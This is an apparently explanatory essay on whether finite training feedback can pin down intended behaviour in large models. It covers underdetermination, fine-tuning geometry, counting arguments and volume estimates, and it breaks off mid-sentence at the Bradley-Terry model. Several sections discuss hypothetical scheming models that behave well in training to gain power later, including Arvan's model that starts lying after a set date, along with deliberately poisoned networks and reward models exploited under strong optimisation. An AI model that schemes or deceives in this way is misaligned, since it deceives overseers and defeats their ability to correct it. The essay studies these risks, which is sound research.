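# Can finite feedback pin down intended behaviour in high-dimensional AI models?

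## What does it mean to say that feedback cannot pin down a model's behaviour?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, pursue this largely by training the models on feedback, which includes sample answers, ratings, and judgements that one answer is better than another. The feedback is finite, while the model has billions of adjustable numbers and may receive any text as input. Some argue from this mismatch that feedback leaves the model's behaviour largely undetermined. The main reply is that training moves a model along far fewer dimensions than its size suggests. Both positions need to be stated carefully because "dimension" has at least six meanings in this debate and "pin down" has three.

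### How developers train a model

A language model computes its output from its input using parameters, which are numbers set during training. The 15 downloadable models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) have between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, which is the measure of error. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

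Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A developer can use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then apply reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Developers combine these stages in different orders. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation.

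Models receive little feedback relative to their number of parameters. *GAW-PO* (2026) experiments on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with about 209,000 preference pairs, 80% of the developers' original set, which is one comparison for roughly every 33,000 parameters.

### The argument, premise by premise

Call "intended behaviour" what the developers want the model to do, including in situations they never tested. The argument then goes:

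1. The space of possible behaviours is vast.
2. Finite feedback constrains only part of that space.
3. Many different behaviours therefore fit all the feedback.
4. Most of the behaviours that fit are unintended.
5. Training will therefore probably yield an unintended one.

Step 1 is arithmetic. A system that answers only yes or no to 1,000 possible questions has 2^1000 possible behaviours. If feedback settles 100 of the answers, and those answers don't constrain the other 900, then 2^900 behaviours (a number with 271 digits) still fit the feedback. But if the system could only say yes to everything or no to everything, one rated answer would settle its behaviour. Step 3 therefore follows only for a model flexible enough to change its unrated answers while keeping the rated ones.

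*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recounts how image-recognition networks are flexible enough to fit randomly assigned labels, yet generalise well when the labels are real. This flexibility leads to underdetermination, which *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls underspecification. Many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, but some solve the problem in different ways and so act differently on other inputs. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) draws on the philosophy of character to make the same point, arguing that sampled outputs do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them.

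Another defence of step 2 concerns the quality of feedback. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models a human judge as a channel of limited capacity, which loses information when values are reduced to a judgement and again when the judgement is reduced to a click or a rating. Under the paper's assumptions, including this model of the judge, some error remains however much data is collected, so the amount of feedback is not its only limitation.

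Step 4 requires a way of counting. In the yes-or-no case counting is easy, and the premise is robust. Even if the developers did not care about 800 of the 900 unrated answers, only one fitting behaviour in 2^100 would be acceptable. Parameters vary continuously, so "most" has no meaning for them until someone chooses a measure. Even then, equal volumes of parameter space need not hold equal numbers of behaviours, because many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two internal units of a network together with their connections leaves every output unchanged. Step 5, by contrast, is an empirical claim about training, since it requires training to pick among the fits roughly in proportion to their number.

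The conclusion also does not depend on step 3 alone. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a case where the aligned behaviour is the unique best fit to the data and a simpler, misaligned behaviour fits slightly worse. Bayesian inference weighs regions of parameter space by fit and by volume, so it favours the simpler behaviour as long as n/log n is smaller than the difference in complexity divided by the difference in loss, where n is the number of examples. If the complexity difference is 10 and the loss difference is 0.01, it favours the misaligned behaviour until n reaches about 9,100. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and the paper's evidence for a parallel between them comes from experiments with small models, including transformers that learned linear regression and approached the simpler solution first. Still, a data set that singles out the right behaviour may be too small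 for training to find it.

### Six quantities that go by the name of dimension

| Quantity | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Adjustable numbers in the model | 4 billion to 1.6 trillion in the models above |
| Size of the space of behaviours | Distinct ways of turning inputs into outputs | 2^1000 for 1,000 yes-or-no questions |
| Evaluator's features | Properties of an output that bear on how good it is | Unknown |
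| Width of the activations | Internal signals that pass from one layer to the next for each fragment of text | Typically thousands |
| Intrinsic dimension | Fewest freely adjustable directions in which training still reaches a set share of full performance | Varies with model, task and chosen share |
| Description length | Bits needed to specify something from scratch | At most the size of a file that contains it |

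The literature uses "intrinsic dimension" and "effective dimension" loosely. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) lists plain parameter counting among the common notions of intrinsic dimension, which is nearly the opposite of the sense in the table. "Effective dimension" is used for any count of the dimensions that matter in practice, and *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, leaves open how to define it properly in mathematical terms.

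The online essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* and the discussion beneath it show the problem with using the number of internal components that control a model's behaviour to estimate the number of features that values depend on. The essay starts from a formula for the number of demonstrations a learner needs to match an expert whose values depend on k features. Reducing k from 1,000 to 10 cuts that number by a factor of about 200. As evidence that k is small, the essay cites work in which four components of a model's internal signals reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training. A commenter adds that one or a few activation directions (directions in the space of those signals) often control emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

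Another commenter objects that a model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant" as well, yet nobody could convey what an elephant is to an alien by sending one 16-bit number. The number works only inside a model that already has the concept, and most of the concept lies in the weights. So even if a few activation directions carry goodness in a trained network, it doesn't follow that a few examples suffice to teach goodness, because the number of directions doesn't measure how much a learner must find out. The first commenter largely accepts this and offers an upper bound based on the size of the model. A model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each, holds its whole approximation of goodness, along with everything else it has learned, in 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits.

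The objection has a limit, though. Fine-tuning does not address an alien. It starts from a model that already represents a great deal, and what matters then is the number of bits needed to specify the change. A standard result that Wilson presents makes this precise. Fix, before looking at the feedback, a code that assigns every possible behaviour a number of bits; the code may take the pretrained model for granted. If the learned behaviour takes b bits and n is the number of independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

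error on new examples ≤ error on the feedback + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 209,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the error rate of a behaviour that takes 1,000 bits to encode is at most about 4 percentage points higher on new comparisons than on the original ones. At a million bits, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The formula does not include the number of parameters, which is one reason Wilson calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity. A short code for a behaviour does not prove that it is the intended behaviour, and the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the feedback.

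### A linear example

Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 features of its input by a weight and adds up the results. Each example with its correct output gives one equation in the weights. If 100 examples are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, they give 100 equations in 1,000 unknowns. The choices of weights that fit all the feedback exactly then form a flat set of 900 dimensions.

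Suppose a reward model scores answers using two weights, one for accuracy and one for courtesy, and the intended weights are (1, 1). The only feedback is that an answer with one unit of each should score 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example. If pretraining left the weights at (3, 0), the model gives the answer a score of 3. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's feature. Both features equal 1 here, so each step lowers both weights by the same amount, and training stops at (2.5, −0.5). The model now fits the feedback perfectly but gives answers lower scores for being courteous. If the weights had started at (0, 0), the same feedback and algorithm would have led to the intended weights.

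The large case works in the same way. Write X for the table of 100 examples, y for their correct outputs, w for the weights and η for the step size. Gradient descent repeats the step

w ← w − η Xᵀ(Xw − y),

and whatever the errors Xw − y may be, multiplying them by Xᵀ yields a combination of the examples. *Fit without fear* (2021) uses this fact to show that a path which starts in the span of the examples never leaves it. From any other start, the component outside the span, which *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes as not "seen" by the data, keeps its initial value throughout. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi draw the geometric consequence that gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point.

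Feedback alone therefore does not determine which of the fits fine-tuning reaches. That also depends on the algorithm and the pretrained weights, and in 900 of the 1,000 directions it depends on the pretrained weights alone. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) gives the corresponding formula for the error. The error depends only on the part of the difference between pretrained and intended weights that lies in unseen directions, so the size of the difference matters less than where it lies. If the inputs come evenly from all directions, the unseen part holds on average nine tenths of the squared difference, and 100 examples remove only a tenth of the error. Real inputs are less even, and the paper also simulates a model with 1,000 weights whose inputs vary much more in 50 directions than in the rest. When the pretrained weights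 were wrong only in those 50 directions, the error fell to zero well before the number of examples reached 1,000. When they were equally wrong in the other directions instead, fine-tuning did worse except at very small sample sizes.

The example also shows that the reply from low dimension is ambiguous. One common definition of effective dimension, which Wilson reviews, counts the directions in which the training loss curves steeply. Here that count is at most 100. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) interprets the remaining directions as carrying no additional information about the function, which is right for inputs that resemble the training data. But if an input points along one of the 900 flat directions, the output depends entirely on weights that the feedback did not affect. Low effective dimension in this sense is the same fact as underdetermination, so it is reassuring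 only if the flat directions stay irrelevant in use or pretraining has already set them well.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that the closest-fit result holds approximately for nonlinear models whose response to small parameter changes stays well-behaved near the starting parameters. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) analyses a toy network that stays near such a linear regime during fine-tuning but not during pretraining. Practical training also differs from the example in other ways. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales each parameter's step separately and so can leave the span of the examples, and weight decay shrinks even the weights that the data don't affect.

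Fine-tuning can also inherit a different kind of information from its starting point. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a model in which each weight is a product of two trainable numbers. There, fine-tuning inherits which features matter and with which sign, but not how much they matter. Suppose that s features out of d matter and that pretraining has found all but m of them, with correct signs and no false features. On noiseless data, a number of examples of order s + m log d is then enough to recover the target exactly, and only the missing features require a search through all d. With a good pretrained model, a little feedback can therefore be enough. Declèves and colleagues add that how fine-tuning exploits pretraining remains poorly understood in theory.

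### Three strengths of "pin down"

A claim that feedback pins down a model's behaviour may mean that the model is correct on the training distribution (the range of situations the feedback came from), that it stays correct under new conditions, or that it stays correct when something searches hard for its weak points. Whether feedback pins down the behaviour of the reward model with weights (2.5, −0.5) depends on which of these is meant.

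Its scores are exactly right on answers whose accuracy and courtesy are equal, like the one in the feedback. Ordinary learning theory covers this sense. As *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out, the usual guarantee relates sampled examples to average performance under the same loss and distribution. Even then, the average can hide serious failures. For example, one driving model may score better overall than another because it imitates people slightly better on wide, empty roads, even though it handles rare hazards catastrophically worse.

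An accurate but rude answer has features (1, −1) and an intended score of 0, but the reward model gives it 3, just as it did before fine-tuning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a similar example of a cow detector that learned from pictures of cows on grass and fails on a cow standing on sand. They propose testing a model against many separate requirements, each with its own situations and pass mark. If a finished model passes 600 requirements drawn at random from a pool, with 35 fresh examples for each, their theorem supports the claim that it misses at most 1% of all the requirements in the pool by more than 0.1 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. (A model that does worse than this would pass the whole test at most 5% of the time.) These numbers do not depend on the size of the model, so checking behaviour can take far less data than the counting argument might suggest. However, the guarantee covers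 only the requirements in the pool, which someone has to write. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must meet in training before it also satisfies unseen ones.

Strong optimisation is harder still, because the situations a model encounters are no longer independent of its errors. Suppose a system searches for the answer with the highest learned score, with accuracy and courtesy each between −1 and 1. It finds the rude answer (1, −1), which has a learned score of 3 and an intended score of 0, although an answer with an intended score of 2 was available. If courtesy can go as low as −10, the learned score rises to 7.5 while the intended score falls to −9. A similar problem arises in real code generation, where a program can pass every supplied test and run very fast, yet contain a bug on an input that nobody tested. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that more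 capable models can exploit subtler gaps of this kind, so feedback that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor.

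## Are unintended behaviours likelier because there are more of them?

Predicting which behaviour a trained model will have requires a claim about how training selects among the behaviours that fit the feedback, not just a count of them. Several writers rely on the count alone. They reason that far more of the fitting behaviours are unintended than intended, so they expect training to end in an unintended one. Some of these writers count functions, while others count parameter settings or goals, and the answer depends heavily on which they count.

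### Functions that change on a date

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, starts from the number of functions that a language model could learn. People can type anything into it and use it in any situation, so he treats this number as infinite. Then he compares two of the functions. One is "tell humans the truth". A model that has learned the other also tells the truth until it gains power over humanity, at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lies from then on to achieve its goals. Everything that anyone observes before that date fits both. No safety test covers the decisive condition either, Arvan adds, because no model has ever actually held such power. (The date has since passed, but any later one will serve.)

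The construction goes back to Nelson Goodman, who in the 1950s called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions differ for emeralds first examined after that date, and Goodman concluded that observations alone do not determine which description we should extend to them.

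He was right, but the lesson applies to all predictions. Stones have always fallen downwards, which also fits a law under which they stop doing so tomorrow. If the mere existence of such alternatives made aligned behaviour improbable, it would also make it improbable that stones will fall tomorrow. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that we may trust the simplest explanation for nature but not for language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences. This is partly right, since a trained system may well contain a condition that nobody meant to put there. But the argument then depends entirely on what learning algorithms tend to do, not on the infinity of alternatives.

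Even if there were infinitely many misaligned functions, that would not show that they are likelier than aligned ones. For every future date, there is a function that starts to output lies on that date, and another whose outputs stay truthful but switch to a different spelling of "colour". Both sets are infinite, and their members can be paired one to one. Arvan himself writes that infinitely many aligned and misaligned goals fit the same safety tests. To call one kind likelier than the other, he needs a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size or a probability to sets of functions.

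### Does the set of safe models have zero volume?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) specifies a measure, namely Lebesgue measure on the parameters of a ReLU network. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions, and ReLU networks are a common type whose units pass positive signals on and replace negative ones with zero. Yao claims that the robustly safe networks, those that stay safe with a margin of at least ε when the input shifts, have measure zero. A line in a plane also has measure zero, and a dart thrown at random at the plane would hit the line with probability zero.

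A network with a single unit refutes this claim. Suppose its inputs x lie between 0 and 1, its output is wx + b where that is positive and zero otherwise, and a positive output counts as harmful. If w is between −1 and 0 and b is between −3 and −2, the output is zero on all these inputs, and the nearest harmful input is at least 2 away from them. These choices of w and b fill a square of area 1.

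Yao's proof wrongly infers that an arbitrarily small change to a safe network's parameters, in the direction that reduces the margin, brings the margin below ε. This holds for a network whose margin is exactly ε. But Yao also assumes that the margin varies continuously with the parameters, so if a network's margin exceeds ε, the margins of all sufficiently close networks do too. Even if every safe network did have unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it, the safe networks could still have nonzero volume, just as the irrational numbers take up the whole length of the number line although each has fractions arbitrarily close to it.

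The paper further claims that the result survives an error tolerance, so that even the set of networks that act unsafely on only a small share of inputs has zero volume. The proof picks a stricter tolerance at which the volume is zero, then assumes that every network meeting the looser tolerance also meets the stricter one. This is backwards, since a network that fails on 0.8% of inputs meets a tolerance of 1% but not one of 0.5%. The theorem also assumes that the error varies continuously, so if any network away from the edge of the parameter space has an error below the tolerance, its close neighbours do too, and the set has positive volume. This is consistent with a simulation in the paper, in which 186 of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01.

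Some sets of good models have zero volume, for instance when only exact agreement with a target counts as good. Yao argues that training would almost surely miss such sets, because a generic path through a high-dimensional space does not meet a set that is thin enough. But gradient descent does not follow a generic path. In the linear example with 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the exact fits form a flat 900-dimensional set, which has zero volume and is far thinner than the argument requires. Gradient descent with a small enough step size still converges to this set from every starting point.

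The paper also counts the possible functions. There are 2^(2^m) ways to answer yes or no to every string of m bits. If only one is safe, the safe share is 1 in 65,536 for m = 4 and about 1 in 10^308 for m = 10. The arithmetic is correct, but these shares can be read as probabilities only if every function is equally likely.

### Counting schemers

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* presents an argument, based on the number of possible goals, for expecting training to produce a schemer, which is roughly a model that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, quotes two versions of this argument and attacks both. In the strict version, a model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term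 goal, because good behaviour in training will serve that goal. So there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, and other things being equal we should expect stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual form of gradient descent, which processes the data in small batches) to select a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a hazier version of the argument more compelling, although he calls it "not especially principled". In this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid all of them. This is a much weaker claim than the strict version, since it means only that we need a reason before we ignore schemers.

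Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar claim about trained systems in general. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain why an AI would steer towards anything other than its training target. A commenter on the AI Optimists essay quotes their short answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces this reasoning back through older texts. According to one of them, a trillion bits can specify 2 to the trillionth power minds, so any statement about all of them has that many chances to be false. Gyges accepts such reasoning as proof that strange minds are possible, but objects when it is used as a forecast, as in a passage that calls an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges thinks such long odds make sense only if the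 mind is drawn at random from the whole space, or nearly so. Creationists make the same mistake when they compute the chance that a working protein would assemble itself in one go. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could reach one from the other by small changes, however many useless proteins there are.

The comparison shows how a search can find something rare if that thing scores well along the way. Schemers score well by definition, so the comparison gives no reason to think that training would avoid them.

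### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope answer Carlsmith with a parody that has the same form as the strict argument. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise beyond its training data. A network that overfits gets the training examples right and new ones wrong, and it may do almost anything on the new ones. So more networks overfit than generalise, and other things being equal we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

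They work this out for an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. Each of the two numbers can take 10,000 values, which makes 100 million possible problems, and there are 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is therefore

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

The training set contained 992 problems. Fixing the right answers to those leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 mappings, so the feedback lowers an exponent of about 430 million by 4,267. The two authors could not compute the share of the remaining mappings that get more than half of the other problems right, because it was too small for the software they tried, but a rough bound can be found by hand. There are at most 2^99,999,008 ways to choose which of the remaining problems come out right, and a random mapping gets any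 particular half of them right with probability 19,999^−49,999,504. The share is at most the product of these two numbers, which is less than one in 10^184,000,000.

A random draw from the mappings that fit would thus never produce a network that can add. Yet networks trained on the 992 problems generalise to problems they have not seen. The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. Belrose and Pope report instead that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse.

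Neural networks can represent the bad mappings, so the count should include them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by building "poisoned" networks. They added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples while it still learned the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks usually lay close in parameter space to the good ones that SGD finds, but SGD does not end up at the bad ones without the added term.

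So having more bad functions than good ones among those that fit the training data does not by itself make a bad one likely. The parody is weaker evidence about new conditions. Its test problems came from the same range of sums as the training problems, so getting them right shows only success on the training distribution, which is the weakest sense in which feedback can pin down a behaviour. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found across many tasks that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. But a schemer would behave well on those test sets too, as long as it believed they were tests.

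### The principle of indifference

Both the original argument and the parody turn a count into a probability by using the principle of indifference, which gives all outcomes the same probability when there is no reason to favour some of them. Belrose and Pope reply that the principle's apparent success with coins and dice is no evidence for a general rule, because people make dice so that each side comes up equally often. If the principle is applied to the angles at which a die might come to rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on a corner, and if it is applied to "either it happens or it doesn't", it gives everything a probability of one half.

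Bertrand's paradox shows the same problem in a case where we can calculate all the answers. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Pick both endpoints at random and turn the triangle so that one of its corners sits at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
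- Pick a radius, pick a point on it at random, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. It has to fall within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

Every method treats all the possibilities of some kind as equally likely, and the words "a chord at random" give no reason to prefer one method over another. The question has an answer only once somebody specifies how the chord is chosen. Developers do know how a neural network is produced, because they choose both the distribution from which they draw its initial parameters and the algorithm they then run. This procedure determines the probabilities of the various outcomes, whether or not anyone can calculate them,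 so there is no need to guess them by treating the possibilities as equally likely.

Counting goals might still be defensible even if counting functions is not. The philosopher Michael Huemer would assign equal probabilities only over variables that explain the others. If a model had a separate "goal slot" whose content explained everything it did, one could treat all contents as equally likely without treating all behaviours as equally likely, and the parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope doubt that training builds such a slot, because keeping general machinery ready for goals that a model does not have would be wasteful. They also argue that a goal is nothing more than patterns of behaviour. They compare the pessimists to Jerry Fodor, who objected that the theory of natural selection could not explain why a frog aims at flies in particular, since a frog that snaps at small black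 dots catches just as many. They reply that evolution only had to produce frogs that snap correctly in the situations frogs are likely to meet.

That reply works better for frogs than for models whose situation is about to change. If someone hangs black beads in front of a frog, the difference between flies and dots starts to matter. The essay itself lists as a major open question which learned patterns prevail in unfamiliar situations.

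### From counting functions to measuring volumes

A better count would measure how much of parameter space each function occupies. Suppose a unit has a weight w and an offset b, both drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. It receives an input x, which is either 0 or 1, and answers yes if wx + b is positive. Four functions are possible, and treating them as equally likely gives each a probability of 1/4. But "always yes" and "always no" each take up 3/8 of the area in the square of possible w and b, and the two functions whose answer depends on the input take up only 1/8 each. For the answer to change with x, w must have the opposite sign to b and a larger magnitude. Any other w gives a constant answer.

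Let x = 0 stand for the time before Arvan's date, x = 1 for the time after it, and "yes" for telling the truth. Feedback from before the date rules out every setting with a negative b. Two functions still fit, so the feedback has not determined the behaviour. However, always telling the truth takes up three quarters of the remaining area, and switching to lying after the date takes up one quarter.

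This is a small example of simplicity bias, the tendency of functions that are simple to specify to take up more of parameter space than complicated ones. Evan Hubinger argues in the discussion beneath the AI Optimists essay that this happens in general because a simpler specification leaves more bits free to take any value. Suppose a program has 20 bits. A behaviour that fixes 5 of them leaves 2^15, or 32,768, programs that produce it. A behaviour that fixes 15 leaves only 32, so the simple behaviour has as many programs as 1,024 complicated ones. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise, so the parody no longer works.

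Measuring volumes also addresses a puzzle that Goodman raised. He pointed out that "grue" is complicated only for people who start from "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define green as grue before the date and bleen after it. Neither vocabulary is logically simpler than the other. But for a network, the architecture and the distribution of initial parameters fix the vocabulary, and researchers can try to measure what is simple in it.

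According to the "volume hypothesis", training generalises well mainly because good solutions fill more of the space of low-loss parameters. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reviews some of the evidence for this. Teney and colleagues found that networks with random parameters already compute very simple functions. Chiang and colleagues searched for networks without using gradients, in one method by drawing random parameters until a network fit the training data. On very simple tasks, the networks they found generalised much like those found by gradient descent.

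Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing, has a formula for such volumes. Take a setting at which the loss has a local minimum, and let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most c above that minimum. As c shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(c) ∼ c^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For example, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with loss up to c form a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, they form a strip. Within a square of side 2 centred on the minimum, the strip's area is 4√c, so λ is 1/2. At c = 0.0001, the disc's area is about 0.0003 and the strip's is 0.04, more than a hundred times as large. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters, and directions that don't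 affect the loss lower λ.

Bayesian inference from n examples in effect allows an excess loss of about 1/n, so a region of parameter space gets a weight of roughly n^−λ times a factor for how well it fits, where λ is the region's coefficient. If two regions fit equally well and their coefficients differ by 10, then at 1,000 examples the region with the smaller coefficient outweighs the other by about 1,000^10, or 10^30, to one, ignoring constants. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the same coefficient to measure complexity in their condition for when a simpler, misaligned behaviour can beat one that fits better. Both calculations depend on how much room each behaviour has in parameter space, and neither uses the number of distinct unintended behaviours.

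### How much room a trained model has

Scherlis and Belrose estimate such volumes in real networks. They start at a trained network, move away from it in a random direction, and find the distance at which its outputs have changed by a set amount. They measure the change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. They combine many such distances to estimate the volume, weighted by the distribution from which the developers drew the initial parameters. The result is the estimated probability that a random draw from that distribution would land in the neighbourhood of the trained network.

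For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, and a divergence of at most 0.01 nats, they estimate this probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The estimate is rough and probably too low, because most of the region's volume can lie in a few directions where it extends very far, and random samples nearly always miss these. They therefore sample flatter directions more often, using statistics that the training algorithm has already collected. This raises the estimates, but they say it is still unclear how close the new estimates are to the true values.

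Even with a wide margin of error, the number implies that models that predict text as Pythia does are extremely rare, yet training routinely reaches them. The probability of finding a behaviour by random sampling therefore tells us little about the probability of training it, and the rarity of safe models doesn't show that training cannot reach them. The relative volume of intended and unintended behaviours among those that fit the training data would be more informative.

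The negative logarithm of the probability is also a description length, here about 1.2 billion bits. With a description that long, the bound on new errors given earlier would need about 40 billion examples to guarantee an error rate within ten percentage points of the one in training. But this length is for describing the whole model from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so finding the description length of its outcome would require measuring volumes around the pretrained parameters instead.

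Poisoned networks allow a direct comparison between good and bad solutions. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters normally, and also trained a poisoned version of it. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, which they attributed to it having learned less. At about 30,000 steps, its losses on the ordinary validation images and on the poison set diverged sharply, and its volume fell below that of the ordinary network. The solution that generalised badly therefore ended up with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

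They think the further claim that SGD picks solutions strictly in proportion to volume is probably false. In a toy model, they show that gradient descent converges exponentially faster along steeply curved directions than along flat ones, which distorts the proportions at small scales. They consider it reasonable to make the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in one low-loss region rather than another is proportional to the volume around it. They also suggest that Adam and similar algorithms may reduce the advantage that simple functions have, which would explain why these algorithms often generalise worse than plain SGD. This caveat matters because developers commonly train language models with Adam or one of its relatives.

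### What is left of the counting argument

Pessimists can accept nearly all of this but point out that good generalisation took decades of trial and error. Developers tried different architectures, step sizes, penalties on large weights and rules for when to stop, and kept whatever lowered the error on held-out data. Even the finding that wider networks never generalise worse depends on such a method. Belrose and Pope note that it holds when one scales the initial parameters and the learning rate to the width in a particular way. Developers could reduce overfitting by trial and error because they could detect it by testing on fresh examples. A schemer would pass that test, so they could not select against it in the same way. The experiments with randomly drawn networks weaken this reply somewhat, because they did not rely on a clever training algorithm, but they covered only very simple tasks,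 and people had also found the architectures by trial and error.

Another commenter beneath the essay gives up uniform counting but keeps the conclusion. The commenter grants that an argument of this sort always needs some measure but maintains that the choice hardly matters, because under any reasonable description of what networks favour, the fitting solutions that generalise in unwanted ways vastly outweigh the others. An opponent asks why the same reasoning does not rule out everything that deep learning already does well. Assistants follow instructions unlike any in their training, even in other languages when the instruction data were in English. When Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent with a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes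 was enough to fix this, even though astronomically many odd policies would also have fitted the new data. The opponent has the stronger argument, at least for ordinary tasks.

Scheming is harder to dismiss in this way, because a bias towards simplicity does not necessarily favour what anyone intended. In the example with w and b, suppose that a law changes on the date in question and the right answer changes with it. The same preference for constant answers now makes the wrong behaviour three times as likely as the right one. A commenter on the AI Optimists essay applies the point to goals, arguing that "the goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be there, and that the simplest goal is unlikely to be a good one. Training data would not remove such goals from a model capable of scheming, because the model would give the right answers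 in training whatever its goal was.

Belrose and Pope have a parody for this argument too. An overfitting network could do something very simple outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer, so by the same logic SGD should prefer overfitting. This parody is weaker because its premise is false. A network that memorised the 992 sums and answered zero to everything else would have to store 992 answers, which takes about 14,000 bits, whereas a short program can add, so the generalising function is simpler. Poisoned networks likewise have to store many wrong answers. A schemer would not need such a list, because its good behaviour would follow from its goal and its knowledge that it is in training, however many examples the developers added.

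A schemer would need to plan and keep track of its overseers, and the two sides disagree about how readily networks learn to do this. Belrose and Pope argue that networks behave like ensembles of shallow ones, which are ill suited to long chains of if-then reasoning. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change course abruptly at a subtle cue. The commenter agrees that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the false story, but argues that if a system is powerful enough to plan and deceive anyway, training has already produced most of the machinery for this. The commenter also accepts that if scheming is out of the question for other reasons, counting goals provides negligible evidence of danger.

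Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their case against indifference removes a reason to think scheming is likely, but a figure that low would need positive evidence about which of the solutions that fit the training data training tends to produce. Fine-tuning experiments can supply this kind of evidence, but Belrose and Pope make only a few brief remarks on the subject.

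## How much feedback does it take to identify a reward function?

For reward models, theorists can avoid much of the guesswork that counting arguments involve. They assume that people's judgements come from some true reward function and ask which other reward functions would have produced the same judgements. If several would fit even infinitely many judgements, more feedback of the same kind won't single out the true one. If only one would fit, theorists can ask how fast the error shrinks as the number of judgements grows.

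### What a comparison reveals

Most work on reward models uses the Bradley-Terry model of preference comparisons. It assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

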